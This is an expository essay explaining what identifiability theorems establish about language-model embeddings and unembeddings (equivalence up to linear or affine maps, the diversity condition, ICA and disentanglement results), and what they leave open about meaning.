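# What identifiability theorems fix about a language model's representations, and what they leave open about meaning

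## What it means to identify a representation

A statistical model is identifiable when no two different internal settings produce the same probabilities. The idea has a long history in statistics and econometrics, but deep learning researchers took it up in earnest only in the last decade. They ask whether two networks that make exactly the same predictions also represent their inputs in the same way. For language models, some theorems show that the representations are the same up to a class of transformations, usually the invertible linear ones.

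Interpretability researchers hope to find meaning in a model's internals by looking for directions in its vectors that correspond to properties such as gender, tense or truth. The model's predictions may determine such a direction, in which case every model with the same predictions has it, or the direction may be an accident of one training run. Identifiability theorems help distinguish these cases. Whether they also settle what the direction means is a separate and partly philosophical question.

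### The next-token predictor

A language model of the familiar kind takes in a text and gives every token (a word or piece of a word from a fixed list) a probability of coming next. Write x for the text so far, the context, and y for a candidate token. Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2025), in *All or None*, write the model as

p(y | x) = exp(f(x) · g(y)) / Z(x).

The vector f(x) is the embedding. The network computes it from the whole context just before it predicts the next token, so all the complicated machinery of a modern model sits inside f. The vector g(y) is the unembedding, and it is much simpler: the model stores one such vector for each token in a look-up table. The dot product f(x) · g(y), which multiplies matching coordinates and adds up the results, is the token's score. Exponentiating makes every score positive, and dividing by Z(x), the sum over all tokens, makes the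 probabilities add up to 1. Training adjusts f and g so that the tokens that really came next get higher probability. (Elsewhere "embedding" often means the vector a model looks up for a token on its way in. Here it always means f(x).)

*On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* (Roeder, Metz and Kingma, 2020) places GPT-2, GPT-3 and some image models in this family. The form describes only the last step of the computation, so *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (2026) considers only f and g, the representations that the existing theorems cover. A vector from an earlier layer passes through the rest of the network before the model computes the score. However, *Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning* (Nelson, Fumero and colleagues, 2026) proves an approximate guarantee for earlier layers, provided the layers after them do not distort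 distances too much.

Two models can have different representations and still make the same predictions. Suppose a model has two-dimensional vectors and three tokens. For some context the embedding is (2, 1), and the unembeddings are (1, 0) for "cat", (0, 1) for "dog" and (0, 0) for "the". Each token's score is the dot product of the embedding and its unembedding, so the scores are 2, 1 and 0, which give probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. A second model changes every embedding (a, b) into (a + b, b) and every unembedding (c, d) into (c, d − c). The context's embedding becomes (3, 1), the unembedding for "cat" becomes (1, −1), and the other two unembeddings stay the same. The scores are again 2, 1 and 0. The two changes cancel in the dot product for every other context too, so the predictions alone can't distinguish the models.

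Applying any invertible matrix to the embeddings and its inverse transpose to the unembeddings also leaves the model's predictions unchanged. Next-token prediction therefore identifies the embedding at best up to an invertible linear map, as *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) notes. Unlike a rotation, such a map can change lengths and angles.

Adding the same vector to all the unembeddings also leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, because every token's score in a given context shifts by the same amount and dividing by Z(x) cancels the shift. Marconato and colleagues therefore choose one token y₀ as a pivot and work with the pivot difference g₀(y) = g(y) − g(y₀), which the added vector does not change.

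### Identifiability, strict and up to a class

In the strict sense, a model is identifiable if any two parameter settings θ and θ′ that give the same probability distribution p are equal. Neural networks don't meet this definition. As Roeder and colleagues point out, swapping two neurons in a hidden layer, along with their incoming and outgoing connections, changes the parameters but not the function the network computes.

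That failure is harmless, and comparing the functions f and g instead of their parameters avoids it. The cat-and-dog example is more serious because the functions themselves differ. Theorists therefore use a weaker standard, under which a model is identifiable up to a class of transformations if any two models with the same output distribution differ only by a transformation in that class. For the linear class, this means that one model's embeddings are an invertible matrix times the other's, and its unembeddings are related to the other's by a second invertible matrix. The toy case showed only the easier direction, that some linear changes leave the predictions unchanged. The theorem that next-token predictors meet the weaker standard, given enough variety among the tokens, requires a separate proof.

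Permitted transformations sort models into equivalence classes, where two models belong to the same class if a permitted transformation turns one into the other. Every model is identifiable up to "any change that preserves the predictions", so a theorem that establishes only this is uninformative. A theorem is more informative when the class it names is small and can be described independently of the predictions.

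An invariant is a property that every permitted transformation leaves unchanged. If the equivalence class contains exactly the models with a given set of predictions, its invariants are the properties that those predictions guarantee. Marconato and colleagues look for such invariants when they ask which linear patterns, if they appear in one model, must appear in every model with the same distribution.

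Linear maps do not, in general, preserve two kinds of properties that people often read off vectors. The first kind depends on the basis, the set of axes along which one reads a vector's coordinates. The context's first coordinate was 2 in the first toy model and 3 in the second, so a claim about "what the first coordinate encodes" may be true of one model and false of the other. The second kind depends on the metric, the rule that gives lengths, angles and distances. The angle between the unembeddings of "cat" and "dog" is 90 degrees in the first model and 135 degrees in the second. The score stays the same because it pairs a vector from one space with a vector from the other, and the changes to the two spaces cancel. The angle between two unembeddings involves only one space, so it can change.

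### Temperature as the model case

Temperature scales are a familiar example of this. To convert Celsius to Fahrenheit, we multiply by 9/5 and add 32. This is an affine map, the one-dimensional case of multiplying by a matrix and then adding a fixed vector. If one pan of water is at 30 °C and another is at 60 °C, the second reading is twice the first. In Fahrenheit the readings are 86 and 140, and the ratio is about 1.6. The water is the same in both cases, so the ratio of 2 depends on the Celsius scale.

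Ratios of temperature changes are the same in Celsius and Fahrenheit. If a room warms from 10 °C to 20 °C in the morning and to 40 °C in the afternoon, it rises by 10 degrees and then by 20. In Fahrenheit it goes from 50 to 68 to 104, rising by 18 and then by 36. The second rise is twice the first on both scales, because subtracting one reading from another removes the added 32, and dividing one difference by another removes the factor of 9/5. Ratios of differences are therefore invariant under affine maps, unlike ratios of readings.

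The general account comes from the psychologist Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*. A committee of the British Association for the Advancement of Science had debated for years whether human sensation could be measured, and had disbanded without agreement. Stevens proposed a more tractable question about any scale: how can its values be transformed so that it still serves its purpose? He distinguished four types of scale by the transformations they allow.

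| Scale | Permitted changes to the numbers | Example | A statistic that becomes legitimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Any one-to-one substitution | Numbers that identify football players | The most common class |
| Ordinal | Any increasing function | Hardness of minerals | The median |
| Interval | Multiply by a positive constant, add a constant | Celsius, Fahrenheit | The mean |
| Ratio | Multiply by a positive constant | Length, temperature in kelvins | Standard deviation divided by the mean |

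Each row permits fewer changes than the row above it, so more statements remain meaningful. On the kelvin scale, zero is not a convention, so it again makes sense to call one reading twice another. (Stevens calls the interval-scale changes the "general linear group"; this report calls them affine maps.) The unembeddings of a language model resemble Celsius readings, because one can shift them all together without changing the model's output probabilities, while the pivot differences have a fixed zero. With vectors, though, the single multiplier becomes a matrix, which can mix directions and stretch some more than others, so fewer statements remain meaningful than with temperature.

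The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* reports that several physicists objected to Stevens's classification because they denied that sorting or ranking things counts as measurement. Their objection doesn't affect his test of invariance, and later theorists gave that test a firmer basis. In what became the representational theory of measurement, they started with relations among objects, such as one rod being longer than another, and proved which numerical scales can represent those relations and which transformations convert one such scale into another. An identifiability theorem works in much the same way. It starts with next-token probabilities instead of observed relations, and it shows which transformations can relate representations that produce the same probabilities.

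The comparison with temperature scales is imperfect because someone who converts Celsius to Fahrenheit already knows that both measure temperature, and can check them against physical things such as a pan of water or expanding mercury. Two language models whose embeddings differ by a matrix are like two columns of figures with a known conversion rule but no headings. The figures may measure something, but we can't learn what it is from the rule.

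### Statistical and structural identifiability

Nelson and colleagues define the two sides of this gap separately, and say that earlier work had generally conflated them. Statistical identifiability concerns the parameter settings that minimise a model's expected loss on some data distribution. The representation is statistically identifiable up to a class of transformations if, for any two of those settings, the resulting functions f and f′ satisfy f = h(f′) for some h in the class. The definition includes a tolerance ε, so it also covers representations that match only approximately. In practical terms, different training runs reach the same representation, up to a transformation in the class.

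Structural identifiability assumes that an unobserved quantity u, a latent variable, helped produce the data, and requires every trained f to match u itself after a suitable transformation. They say that statistical identifiability makes representations consistent, while structural identifiability makes them consistently "correct". They trace the structural notion to econometrics, where Koopmans and Reiersøl asked in 1950 whether only one structure within a model could have generated the observed distribution, a question that assumes a true structure exists.

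An estimate can be perfectly reproducible without describing the process that produced the data. Nelson and colleagues give an example from ordinary regression, in which an analyst fits a straight line to data that follow a curve. Suppose y is x squared plus noise, with x spread evenly between 0 and 1. With enough data, everyone who fits a line by least squares gets the same slope of 1 and intercept of −1/6, although no process with that slope and intercept produced the data. The fitted line is the nearest straight line to the true curve, and Nelson and colleagues allow that this much about the process is structurally identified. But to know that it is the nearest line and not the curve itself, the analyst needs information about the process that the fit did not provide.

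The statistical result for next-token predictors, as Nelson and colleagues restate it, holds even if the model cannot match the true distribution of text, as long as there is a unique best approximation and training finds it. Two training runs could therefore converge on the same inaccurate distribution.

We can't conclude anything about the world from statistical identifiability alone. Its definition involves a distribution of data, a loss, a family of models and a class of transformations, but not what the data are about. If a program emitted strings of invented tokens according to fixed rules, two predictors trained on enough of its output could satisfy the definition even though the strings describe nothing.

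Only experiments can show how closely real models approach even the statistical ideal. Nelson and colleagues took two independently trained copies of Pythia-160M, a small open language model, and fitted the best map from one copy's representations to the other's. When they allowed any linear map, the average remaining error was 13.1 percent of the diameter of the representation space. The error was 15.0 percent when they allowed only rotations, reflections and an overall rescaling, and 21.9 percent when they allowed only a reordering of coordinates. The two runs clearly have much in common, but an error of 13 percent seems much too large to call the linear alignment excellent, as Nelson and colleagues do.

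Structural identifiability would establish more, but it requires more assumptions. In Nelson and colleagues' version, the latent variables must be independent of one another and not normally distributed, and the process that turns them into data must roughly preserve distances at small scales, an assumption they concede is hard to test. The model must also reconstruct its input perfectly, a condition that applies to a different kind of network from a next-token predictor. Other theorems make different assumptions, but each has to assume that some latent variables u exist, and the data do not show that they do.

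If we know a language model's representation only up to a class of transformations, we might have recovered concepts, provided the vectors match hidden variables that shaped the text, such as tense or topic. We might instead have recovered something closer to sense, Gottlob Frege's term for the way an expression presents what it refers to. Or we might have recovered only structure, a pattern of relations that any other collection of things would fit equally well if it were arranged in the same way.

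## Why models with equal predictions differ by a linear map

In the cat-and-dog example, a second model applied a matrix to the first model's embeddings, changed the unembeddings to match, and made the same predictions. Roeder and colleagues proved the converse in 2020. If two models make the same predictions and their tokens are varied enough, such a matrix must relate their embeddings, however differently their networks work inside. The proof needs only logarithms and matrix inversion.

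### The proof

Suppose two next-token predictors, (f, g) and (f′, g′), have the same list of tokens and use vectors of the same dimension d, and that p(y | x) = p′(y | x) for every context x and token y. How does f relate to f′?

The normalising constant Z(x) makes a direct comparison awkward, because it depends on all the tokens at once and may differ between the two models. Ratios remove it. Divide the probability of a token y by the probability of the pivot y₀:

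p(y | x) / p(y₀ | x) = exp(f(x) · g(y)) / exp(f(x) · g(y₀)).

Both probabilities have the same Z(x) in the denominator, so it cancels. Taking logarithms turns the right-hand side into the difference between two scores, which is the dot product of the embedding and the pivot difference:

log [p(y | x) / p(y₀ | x)] = f(x) · g₀(y).

The same holds for the second model, and since the two models have equal probabilities,

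f(x) · g₀(y) = f′(x) · g₀′(y)

for every context and every token. In the toy example, with "the" as the pivot, "cat" has a probability of 0.665 and "the" has 0.090, and the logarithm of their ratio is 2. The first model gets this number from (2, 1) · (1, 0) and the second from (3, 1) · (1, −1).

One such equation gives a single number about an embedding that has d coordinates, so we need d of them. Choose d tokens other than the pivot, and write their pivot differences side by side as the columns of a square matrix, L for the first model and L′ for the second. The d equations then become one:

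Lᵀ f(x) = L′ᵀ f′(x),

where ᵀ marks the transpose, the matrix with its rows and columns swapped. If L has an inverse, so does Lᵀ, and multiplying both sides by the inverse of Lᵀ gives

f(x) = M f′(x), with M = (Lᵀ)⁻¹ L′ᵀ.

M depends only on the unembeddings, so the same matrix converts one network's embeddings into the other's for every text. *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* notes that the two networks can have different architectures and numbers of layers. In the toy example, M subtracts the second coordinate from the first, which turns (3, 1) back into (2, 1).

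The result for the unembeddings follows by substitution. Putting M f′(x) in place of f(x) and rearranging gives

f′(x) · (Mᵀ g₀(y) − g₀′(y)) = 0

for every context. If the embeddings between them cover all d directions, only the zero vector has a dot product of zero with every one of them, so the bracket must be zero. The full result is therefore

f(x) = M f′(x) and g₀(y) = M⁻ᵀ g₀′(y),

where M⁻ᵀ is the inverse of the transpose of M.

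The two changes cancel because we can move a matrix from one vector in a dot product to the other by transposing it. The dot product of M f′(x) and M⁻ᵀ g₀′(y) therefore equals the dot product of f′(x) and MᵀM⁻ᵀ g₀′(y), which is the dot product of f′(x) and g₀′(y) because MᵀM⁻ᵀ is the identity matrix. If M doubles the first coordinate of every embedding, M⁻ᵀ halves the first coordinate of every pivot difference. If M is a rotation, M⁻ᵀ equals M, so the embeddings and pivot differences rotate in the same way.

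Roeder and colleagues state the second half of the theorem differently. They give the unembeddings their own matrix B, with no stated connection to M, and apply it to the unembeddings themselves rather than to their differences. This is false in general. Adding (1, 0) to every unembedding in the first toy model changes no probability, but it moves the unembedding of "the" from (0, 0) to (1, 0). No matrix can do that, because every matrix sends the zero vector to itself. An intermediate step in their appendix does establish an affine relation, whose fixed shift disappears when we subtract one unembedding from another. Marconato and colleagues correctly state the result for pivot differences, with the matrix M⁻ᵀ.

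### The diversity condition

The proof assumed that L has an inverse, which requires the pivot differences to span the d-dimensional space, and that the embeddings span it too. These two spanning requirements make up the diversity condition. Spanning d dimensions takes at least d pivot differences, and each one uses a different token besides the pivot, so the model needs at least d + 1 tokens.

If we remove "dog" from the toy example, the vectors still have two coordinates, but the only pivot difference left is (1, 0), for "cat". The second coordinate of an embedding then has no effect on any prediction. A context with the embedding (2, 1) could have (2, 57) instead, and a model could use the second coordinate to store the length of the text, or the square of that length, without changing any probability. In general, no matrix converts the embeddings of one such model into those of another.

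Language models have far more tokens than the condition requires. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, give the example of GPT-2, which has about 50,000 tokens and vectors with at most thousands of dimensions. But an image classifier with ten classes can satisfy the condition only if its vectors have nine dimensions or fewer, which Roeder and colleagues concede may be restrictive.

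Having enough tokens is necessary but not sufficient, because 50,000 vectors could all lie in one plane. Roeder and colleagues consider this unlikely, since a network starts from random weights, and random vectors have zero probability of all lying exactly in one plane. But training could still leave the vectors with almost no variation in some direction. The inverse of L then has very large entries, and a tiny difference between two models' probabilities may accompany a large difference between their embeddings. Roeder and colleagues suggest picking other tokens to build L, which helps if the first choice was unlucky, but not if the whole vocabulary barely varies in that direction.

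Only one of the two models has to satisfy the condition. If f(x) = M f′(x) and the vectors f(x) span the space, then M has full rank, so it has an inverse and the other model's embeddings f′(x) span the space too. Every choice of pivot and d tokens for which L has an inverse gives the same M, because two matrices that agree on a spanning set of embeddings are equal.

### When "linear" becomes "affine"

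Some models add an output bias b(y) to each token's score. The bias depends on the token but not on the context, so it can make common tokens more likely in every context. If training can set these biases freely, the model's predictions no longer determine the origin of the embeddings.

Suppose we add a vector c to every embedding. The score of token y rises by c · g(y), which is the same in every context, so lowering b(y) by that amount restores the original score. In the toy example, adding (1, 1) to the embedding (2, 1) changes the scores of "cat", "dog" and "the" from 2, 1 and 0 to 3, 2 and 0. Biases of −1, −1 and 0 restore the original scores in this context and every other.

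The proof barely changes. Each of the d equations now includes a constant, the difference between the biases of a token and the pivot, and inverting L gives

f(x) = M f′(x) + c,

which is an affine map. The pivot differences still satisfy g₀(y) = M⁻ᵀ g₀′(y), and the biases take up the rest.

Roeder et al. and Marconato et al. avoid stating a separate theorem by including the bias in the dot product. They add a coordinate to each embedding that always equals 1, and store the bias as the matching coordinate of the unembedding. The map between two such enlarged models is linear, but because it must keep the added coordinate equal to 1, it multiplies the original coordinates by a matrix and adds a shift. Whether a paper reports linear or affine identifiability can therefore depend on whether it counts the constant as part of the embedding.

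Without a bias, an embedding of zero gives every token the same probability, so the zero point of the embedding space matters for prediction. With a free bias, the zero point has no effect on prediction and is a convention, like zero on the Celsius scale.

Adding the same vector to every unembedding never changes the probabilities, whether or not the model has a bias. Pivot differences cancel this vector, while *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* rules it out by requiring the unembeddings to sum to zero.

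### Models that do not fill their space

The theorem so far requires the models to have the same dimension and at least one of them to satisfy the diversity condition. Marconato and colleagues drop both requirements. They first work out which parts of the vectors affect the dot product.

Suppose a model has three-dimensional vectors, every embedding has the form (a, b, 0), and every pivot difference has the form (r, 0, s). The dot product of an embedding and a pivot difference is then ar. The number b may vary from context to context and s from token to token, but neither affects any prediction, so the model effectively uses only one of its three dimensions.

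To make this precise, let F be the space that the embeddings span and G the space that the pivot differences span. Projecting a vector onto a space means dropping the part of it perpendicular to that space. Marconato and colleagues define ℳ as the result of projecting G onto F, and 𝒩 as the result of projecting F onto G. (They write these as script letters, and ℳ is not the matrix M.) For every context and token, the dot product of f(x) and g₀(y) equals the dot product of their projections onto ℳ and 𝒩. In the example, both ℳ and 𝒩 are the first axis. (The paper uses the same pair of spaces but misprints one projection matrix: the matrix that projects onto span(e₁, e₃) is e₁e₁ᵀ + e₃e₃ᵀ.)

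The overlap of F and G can't replace ℳ and 𝒩 in the definition, because it loses components that affect the dot product when the two spaces meet at an angle. For example, suppose that in a plane the embeddings lie along the horizontal axis and the pivot differences lie along the diagonal. The two lines share only the zero vector, yet (a, 0) · (r, r) = ar, which need not be zero. In this case ℳ is the horizontal axis and 𝒩 is the diagonal, so the definition keeps the components that determine the dot product.

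ℳ and 𝒩 always have the same dimension, which Marconato and colleagues call the model's effective complexity. This number is also the rank of a table with a row for every context and a column for every token, where each entry is the logarithm of the ratio of the token's probability to the pivot's. The rank is the smallest number of coordinates with which dot products can reproduce the table. Since the table depends only on the model's predictions, two models with the same predictions have the same effective complexity, even if one's vectors have far more coordinates than the other's.

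Their Theorem 5 gives the complete correspondence. Two models, of whatever dimensions, have the same output distribution if and only if

- they have the same effective complexity, and
- one invertible linear map connects the ℳ-parts of their embeddings and another connects the 𝒩-parts of their pivot differences, with the two maps matched so that all dot products agree.

The "if" direction is easy because equal dot products give equal probabilities. The "only if" direction is the identifiability result, and it requires no diversity condition. The equivalence class now contains exactly the models that make the same predictions, and it can be described using only vectors and linear maps.

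When a model satisfies the diversity condition, ℳ and 𝒩 are both the whole space and its effective complexity is d. If two models both satisfy the condition and have the same dimension, Theorem 5 reduces to the earlier result. If their dimensions differ, their predictions can't be identical. A model with 1,000 dimensions can exactly reproduce the predictions of one with an effective complexity of 768 only if 232 of its dimensions have no effect on them.

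The drawback of this generality is that Theorem 5 does not constrain anything outside ℳ and 𝒩. In the three-dimensional example, b can be any function of the context and s any function of the token. Two models with identical predictions can therefore have full embeddings that are not related by any matrix, since only their ℳ-parts have to be.

Marconato and colleagues doubt that this freedom produces large distortions in trained models. Researchers often plot a model's vectors along the few directions in which they vary most. If the directions that don't affect prediction contained large distortions, the plots would mostly show those distortions, but published plots often show orderly patterns. One possible reason is that the models satisfy the diversity condition, and another is that the architecture or the training algorithm favours representations without such distortions. The theorem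 can't be used to determine which explanation is right, because it concerns a model's predictions and not how the model came to make them.

### From equal predictions to trained models

Roeder and colleagues illustrated their theorem with a much older kind of language model. They trained two small word-embedding networks on the Billion Word dataset, using two-dimensional vectors so that they could plot them. The two plots looked different, but when they applied the matrix that best converted the first set of vectors into the second, the two sets nearly coincided. A two-by-two matrix has only four adjustable numbers, far too few to make a large set of unrelated points overlap, so the match was evidence of a linear relation.

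In a comparison of four sizes of GPT-2 on about 2,000 sentences, after the best linear alignment, final-layer vectors were more strongly correlated across models than vectors from three earlier layers. This agrees with the theory but doesn't test it closely. The models differ in width and in how well they predict text, so they don't have the equal distributions that the theorem requires.

The theorem covers only the final-layer vectors, and it requires the two models' distributions to be exactly equal on every context. Independently trained models will almost never meet this requirement. Even perfect training might not help, because some strings never occur in real text. A model of this form gives every string a probability above zero, so it can approach the true distribution but never reach it. The models must also share a vocabulary, although Marconato and colleagues conjecture that a version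 of their result holds for the tokens that two vocabularies have in common.

Nearly equal predictions do not guarantee a nearly linear relation between two models' embeddings if we measure closeness by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which next-token training in effect reduces. Nielsen and colleagues prove that two models can be as close as we like by this measure while their embeddings remain far from any linear relation.

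The KL divergence between two models can be small even when they assign very different log-probabilities to unlikely tokens. Changing a probability from one in a billion to one in a trillion hardly affects the divergence, but it changes the logarithm by about 7, and the proof works with logarithms. *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* therefore measures the typical difference between the two models' scores after centring them, and proves that if this logit distance is small enough, the embeddings must be close to linearly related. How small it has to be depends on how much the scores vary in the direction where they vary least, so here too a nearly flat set of vectors requires a smaller distance.

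A small KL divergence limits the logit distance if both models give every token at least some minimum probability, but the limit is very loose. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, that minimum can't exceed one in 50,000, and even at that value the bound on the squared logit distance is about 23 million times the KL divergence. To apply the linear theorem to two real models, one has to compare their scores or vectors directly, because good predictions from both aren't enough.

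## How the classes of transformation compare

If two language models make the same predictions and their tokens are varied enough, an invertible matrix relates their embeddings. Theorems with other assumptions yield other classes of transformation, some much larger than the linear class and some much smaller. Many of these theorems come from independent component analysis (ICA), a family of methods for recovering hidden sources from measurements that mix them.

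### Why independence is not enough

Suppose two people talk at once in a room with two microphones. Each microphone picks up both voices, and ICA is a method for separating them without knowing how the room mixed them. It assumes that the voices are statistically independent, which means that knowing one gives no information about the other. In linear ICA, each recording is a weighted sum of the voices, while nonlinear ICA allows the recordings to be any smooth, invertible function of them.

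If we assume nothing about the sources, we can't identify any single source from the data. Suppose sources u produced the data through a mixing function m. For any invertible map t, the sources t(u) could have produced the same data through a different mixing function, which first undoes t and then applies m. The class of permitted transformations therefore consists of all invertible maps.

Independence rules out many of these maps but leaves infinitely many that scramble the sources, as Hyvärinen and Pajunen proved in *On existence and uniqueness of solutions in nonlinear independent component analysis* (1998; journal version 1999). Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti trace the construction behind this result to Darmois in 1952 in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (2023).

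Given the heights and weights of a large population, we can replace each person's weight with its percentile among people of exactly the same height. At every height the percentiles run evenly from 0 to 100, so a person's height gives no information about their percentile. Height and percentile together still determine weight, so they pass the test for independent sources. But we could also have started with weight and taken the percentile of height among people of that weight, or started with body mass index. Each choice gives a different pair of independent variables that could have produced the data. *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables* (2018) describes this result as absurd, since on independence alone any observed variable could count as a source.

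Machine-learning researchers met the same problem when they tried to train networks to find "disentangled" representations, in which each coordinate follows one hidden factor, such as the colour or size of an object in a picture. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that this is impossible without further assumptions. For any set of independent factors z, there is a second set ẑ with the same distribution, in which every coordinate depends on every coordinate of z. Both sets can produce the same data, so a representation that is disentangled with respect to z is entangled with respect to ẑ. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) adds that even infinite data would not help. The theorem covers arbitrary processes, but the processes behind real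 data may have structure that a method can exploit. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) concludes that the model must be biased towards certain solutions, and that the data must be of a kind for which those solutions are the true ones.

### Which classes contain which

One theorem is stronger than another if the class it names lies inside the other's. The classes in the literature act on a vector (a, b) in these ways:

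- A coordinate-wise map applies a separate invertible function to each coordinate and may reorder them, as in (b, a³).
- An affine map multiplies by an invertible matrix and adds a shift, as in (a + b + 1, b). A linear map has no shift, as in (a + b, b).
- A rigid map keeps every distance the same. Rotations, reflections and shifts are rigid.
- A permutation with scaling reorders the coordinates and multiplies each by a non-zero constant, as in (3b, −2a).
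- A signed permutation only reorders coordinates and flips signs, as in (b, −a).
- The identity changes nothing.

Every signed permutation is a permutation with scaling, every permutation with scaling is linear, every linear map is affine, and every affine map is invertible. But neither the linear maps nor the coordinate-wise maps contain the other class. The map that sends (a, b) to (a + b, b) is linear but mixes the coordinates, while the map that sends (a, b) to (a³, b) is coordinate-wise but not linear, because it stretches some parts of the axis more than others. A theorem that identifies representations up to one of these classes is therefore neither stronger nor weaker than a theorem that identifies them up to the other. Rigid maps and permutations with scaling are also incomparable, since a rotation by 45 degrees mixes coordinates and doubling one coordinate changes distances.

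(Rigid maps lie inside the affine class, but those with a shift lie outside the linear class. Nelson and colleagues treat them as linear by assuming that the representations have mean zero.)

Two of the weaker results about the same representation together give a stronger one, because the map must then belong to both classes. A map that is both linear and coordinate-wise must be a permutation with scaling, and if it also preserves distances, it must be a signed permutation.

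### Why a rotation can be undetectable

Linear ICA assumes the mixing is a matrix, which rules out the percentile trick. Whether the data then determine the sources depends on the shape of the sources' distributions.

Suppose two independent sources each follow a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) with mean 0 and variance 1. The density at (s₁, s₂) is proportional to exp(−(s₁² + s₂²)/2), which depends only on the distance from the centre, so a plot of many points is a round cloud. The cloud looks the same if we rotate it by 45 degrees. The new coordinates are (s₁ + s₂)/√2 and (s₁ − s₂)/√2, and they are again independent Gaussians with variance 1. If the original sources were pupils' verbal and numerical ability, "overall ability" and "verbal minus numerical" would fit the data equally well. Statisticians have known this problem for decades from factor analysis, where they call it factor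 rotation.

Now suppose that each source is spread evenly between −1 and 1. The cloud fills a square, and rotating it by 45 degrees turns it into a diamond. The coordinates of the diamond are no longer independent, because if the first is near its largest value, the second must be near 0. Only the eight symmetries of the square, its quarter-turns and reflections, leave the cloud unchanged, and these are exactly the signed permutations of two coordinates.

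Hyvärinen and colleagues give a short proof for the general case. Suppose the sources s are independent with variance 1, and a matrix A turns them into coordinates x that are also independent with variance 1. Then A must be orthogonal, meaning a rotation or reflection. Since the coordinates of x are independent, the logarithm of their density is a sum of separate functions of x₁, x₂ and so on, and differentiating it with respect to two different coordinates gives zero. If we write the same density in terms of the sources and differentiate twice, we get

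A D Aᵀ = a diagonal matrix,

where D is the diagonal matrix whose entries are the second derivatives of the sources' log-densities. For a Gaussian source with variance 1, the second derivative is −1 everywhere. If all the sources are Gaussian, D is −1 times the identity matrix, and every rotation A satisfies the equation. For a non-Gaussian source the second derivative varies from place to place, so we can pick a point at which all the entries of D differ. The equation then describes a matrix with distinct eigenvalues, and such a matrix has only one set of eigenvectors, apart from their order and signs. Those eigenvectors are the columns of A, and because the matrix is diagonal they must also be the coordinate axes. A is therefore a signed permutation. The proof still works if one source is Gaussian, but not if two are.

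In practice, ICA algorithms look for the directions along which the data are least Gaussian. This works because a sum of independent variables is usually closer to Gaussian than the variables themselves. Kurtosis, which compares the tails of a distribution with those of a Gaussian, is 0 for a Gaussian, −1.2 for one of the evenly spread sources, and −0.6 for the 45-degree mixture of two.

Giving each source a variance of 1 is a convention. If we double a source and halve the corresponding column of the mixing matrix, the data stay the same, so without that convention linear ICA identifies the sources up to permutation and scaling.

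Rotation also explains why non-Gaussian sources don't make the nonlinear version identifiable. We can stretch each evenly spread source until it follows a bell curve, rotate the resulting round cloud by 45 degrees, and undo the stretching. The new sources are also independent and evenly spread between −1 and 1, but each depends on both old sources.

### What changing conditions can fix

Hyvärinen and colleagues describe another way to fix the axes, using changes in the data over time. Suppose two Gaussian sources both have variance 1 in the first minute of a recording, but the variance of one rises to 4 in the second. The cloud of points is round in the first minute and elongated along one axis in the second. A rotation by 45 degrees still can't be detected in the first minute, but it produces correlated coordinates in the second. Sources can also become identifiable in the nonlinear case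 if their distributions vary enough with time or another observed variable. Each coordinate can still be transformed separately, because nothing in the data distinguishes a source from, say, its cube.

*Nonparametric Identification of Latent Concepts* (Zheng, Xie and Zhang, 2025) uses differences between observed categories for the same purpose. In one example, the categories are animals. Pictures of sharks involve the hidden concepts "predator", "sleek body" and "ocean", and pictures of turtles involve "ocean" and "shell". If a model reproduces the distribution of pictures for each animal and uses as few links between animals and concepts as possible, then comparing the two animals separates the concepts unique to sharks from those that turtles have, but doesn't separate "predator" from "sleek body", which always occur together here. With enough categories that combine the concepts differently,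 every concept that varies between categories is identifiable up to a coordinate-wise map with permutation. The concepts must be independent of one another within each category, and the categories must be known in advance.

Song, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Interpretability with Identifiable Temporal-Instantaneous Representation*, apply similar ideas to the internal vectors of language models. They assume that each vector is a linear mixture of hidden variables that influence one another within a token and from one token to the next. An earlier theorem identifies such variables up to a coordinate-wise map with permutation, even when the mixing is nonlinear. If the mixing is linear, this map must also be linear, so it is a permutation with scaling. To fit the model to data, they assume Laplace noise, which has a sharper peak than a Gaussian, because Gaussian noise would make rotations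 undetectable again.

Song and colleagues' other assumptions are demanding. No hidden variable may have a neighbour that is linked to all of that variable's other neighbours, which rules out any variable with exactly one neighbour. Each earlier variable must take more than 4n distinct values with sufficiently different effects, where n is the number of hidden variables at each token. With 10,000 hidden variables per token, that means more than 40,000 values. Song and colleagues also concede that language models are nonlinear inside, and defend linear mixing as a workable approximation.

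When hidden variables are discrete, the remaining freedom is a relabelling of their states. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (Kong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) models a written solution to a problem as the result of hidden choices. For example, someone who solves 2(x + 3) = 14 can divide first and write x + 3 = 7, or expand first and write 2x + 6 = 14. The paper's conditions include that different choices leave different traces in the text. Under these conditions, the distribution of solutions determines the hidden choices and the links between them, but not which state is number 1 and which is number 2. A scale with this freedom is nominal in Stevens's classification.

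The theorem also requires the full distribution of solutions. If a model learns from examples in which division always comes first, the data can't show that dividing was a separate choice. Kong and colleagues prove that the true distribution and one that lacks the solutions missing from the examples then produce identical training data.

### From linear maps to signed permutations

Nelson and colleagues try to narrow the class without assuming anything about hidden sources. Their first theorem concerns an intermediate layer of a network. Write h(x) for the vector at that layer and r for the rest of the network, so that the output is r(h(x)). If a second model always has the same output, then r(h(x)) = r′(h′(x)), and undoing r′ gives

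h′(x) = r′⁻¹(r(h(x))).

The combined map from h to h′ runs forwards through one network and backwards through the other. Suppose that r and r′ stretch or shrink the distance between nearby points by a factor of at most 1 + L. The combined map then changes distances by a factor of at most (1 + L)². A map that nearly preserves distances must lie close to a map that preserves them exactly, which is rigid. The two representations therefore match after a rigid map, with an error of at most

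c √(2L + L²) Δ,

where Δ is the diameter of the representation space and c is a constant that depends on its dimension.

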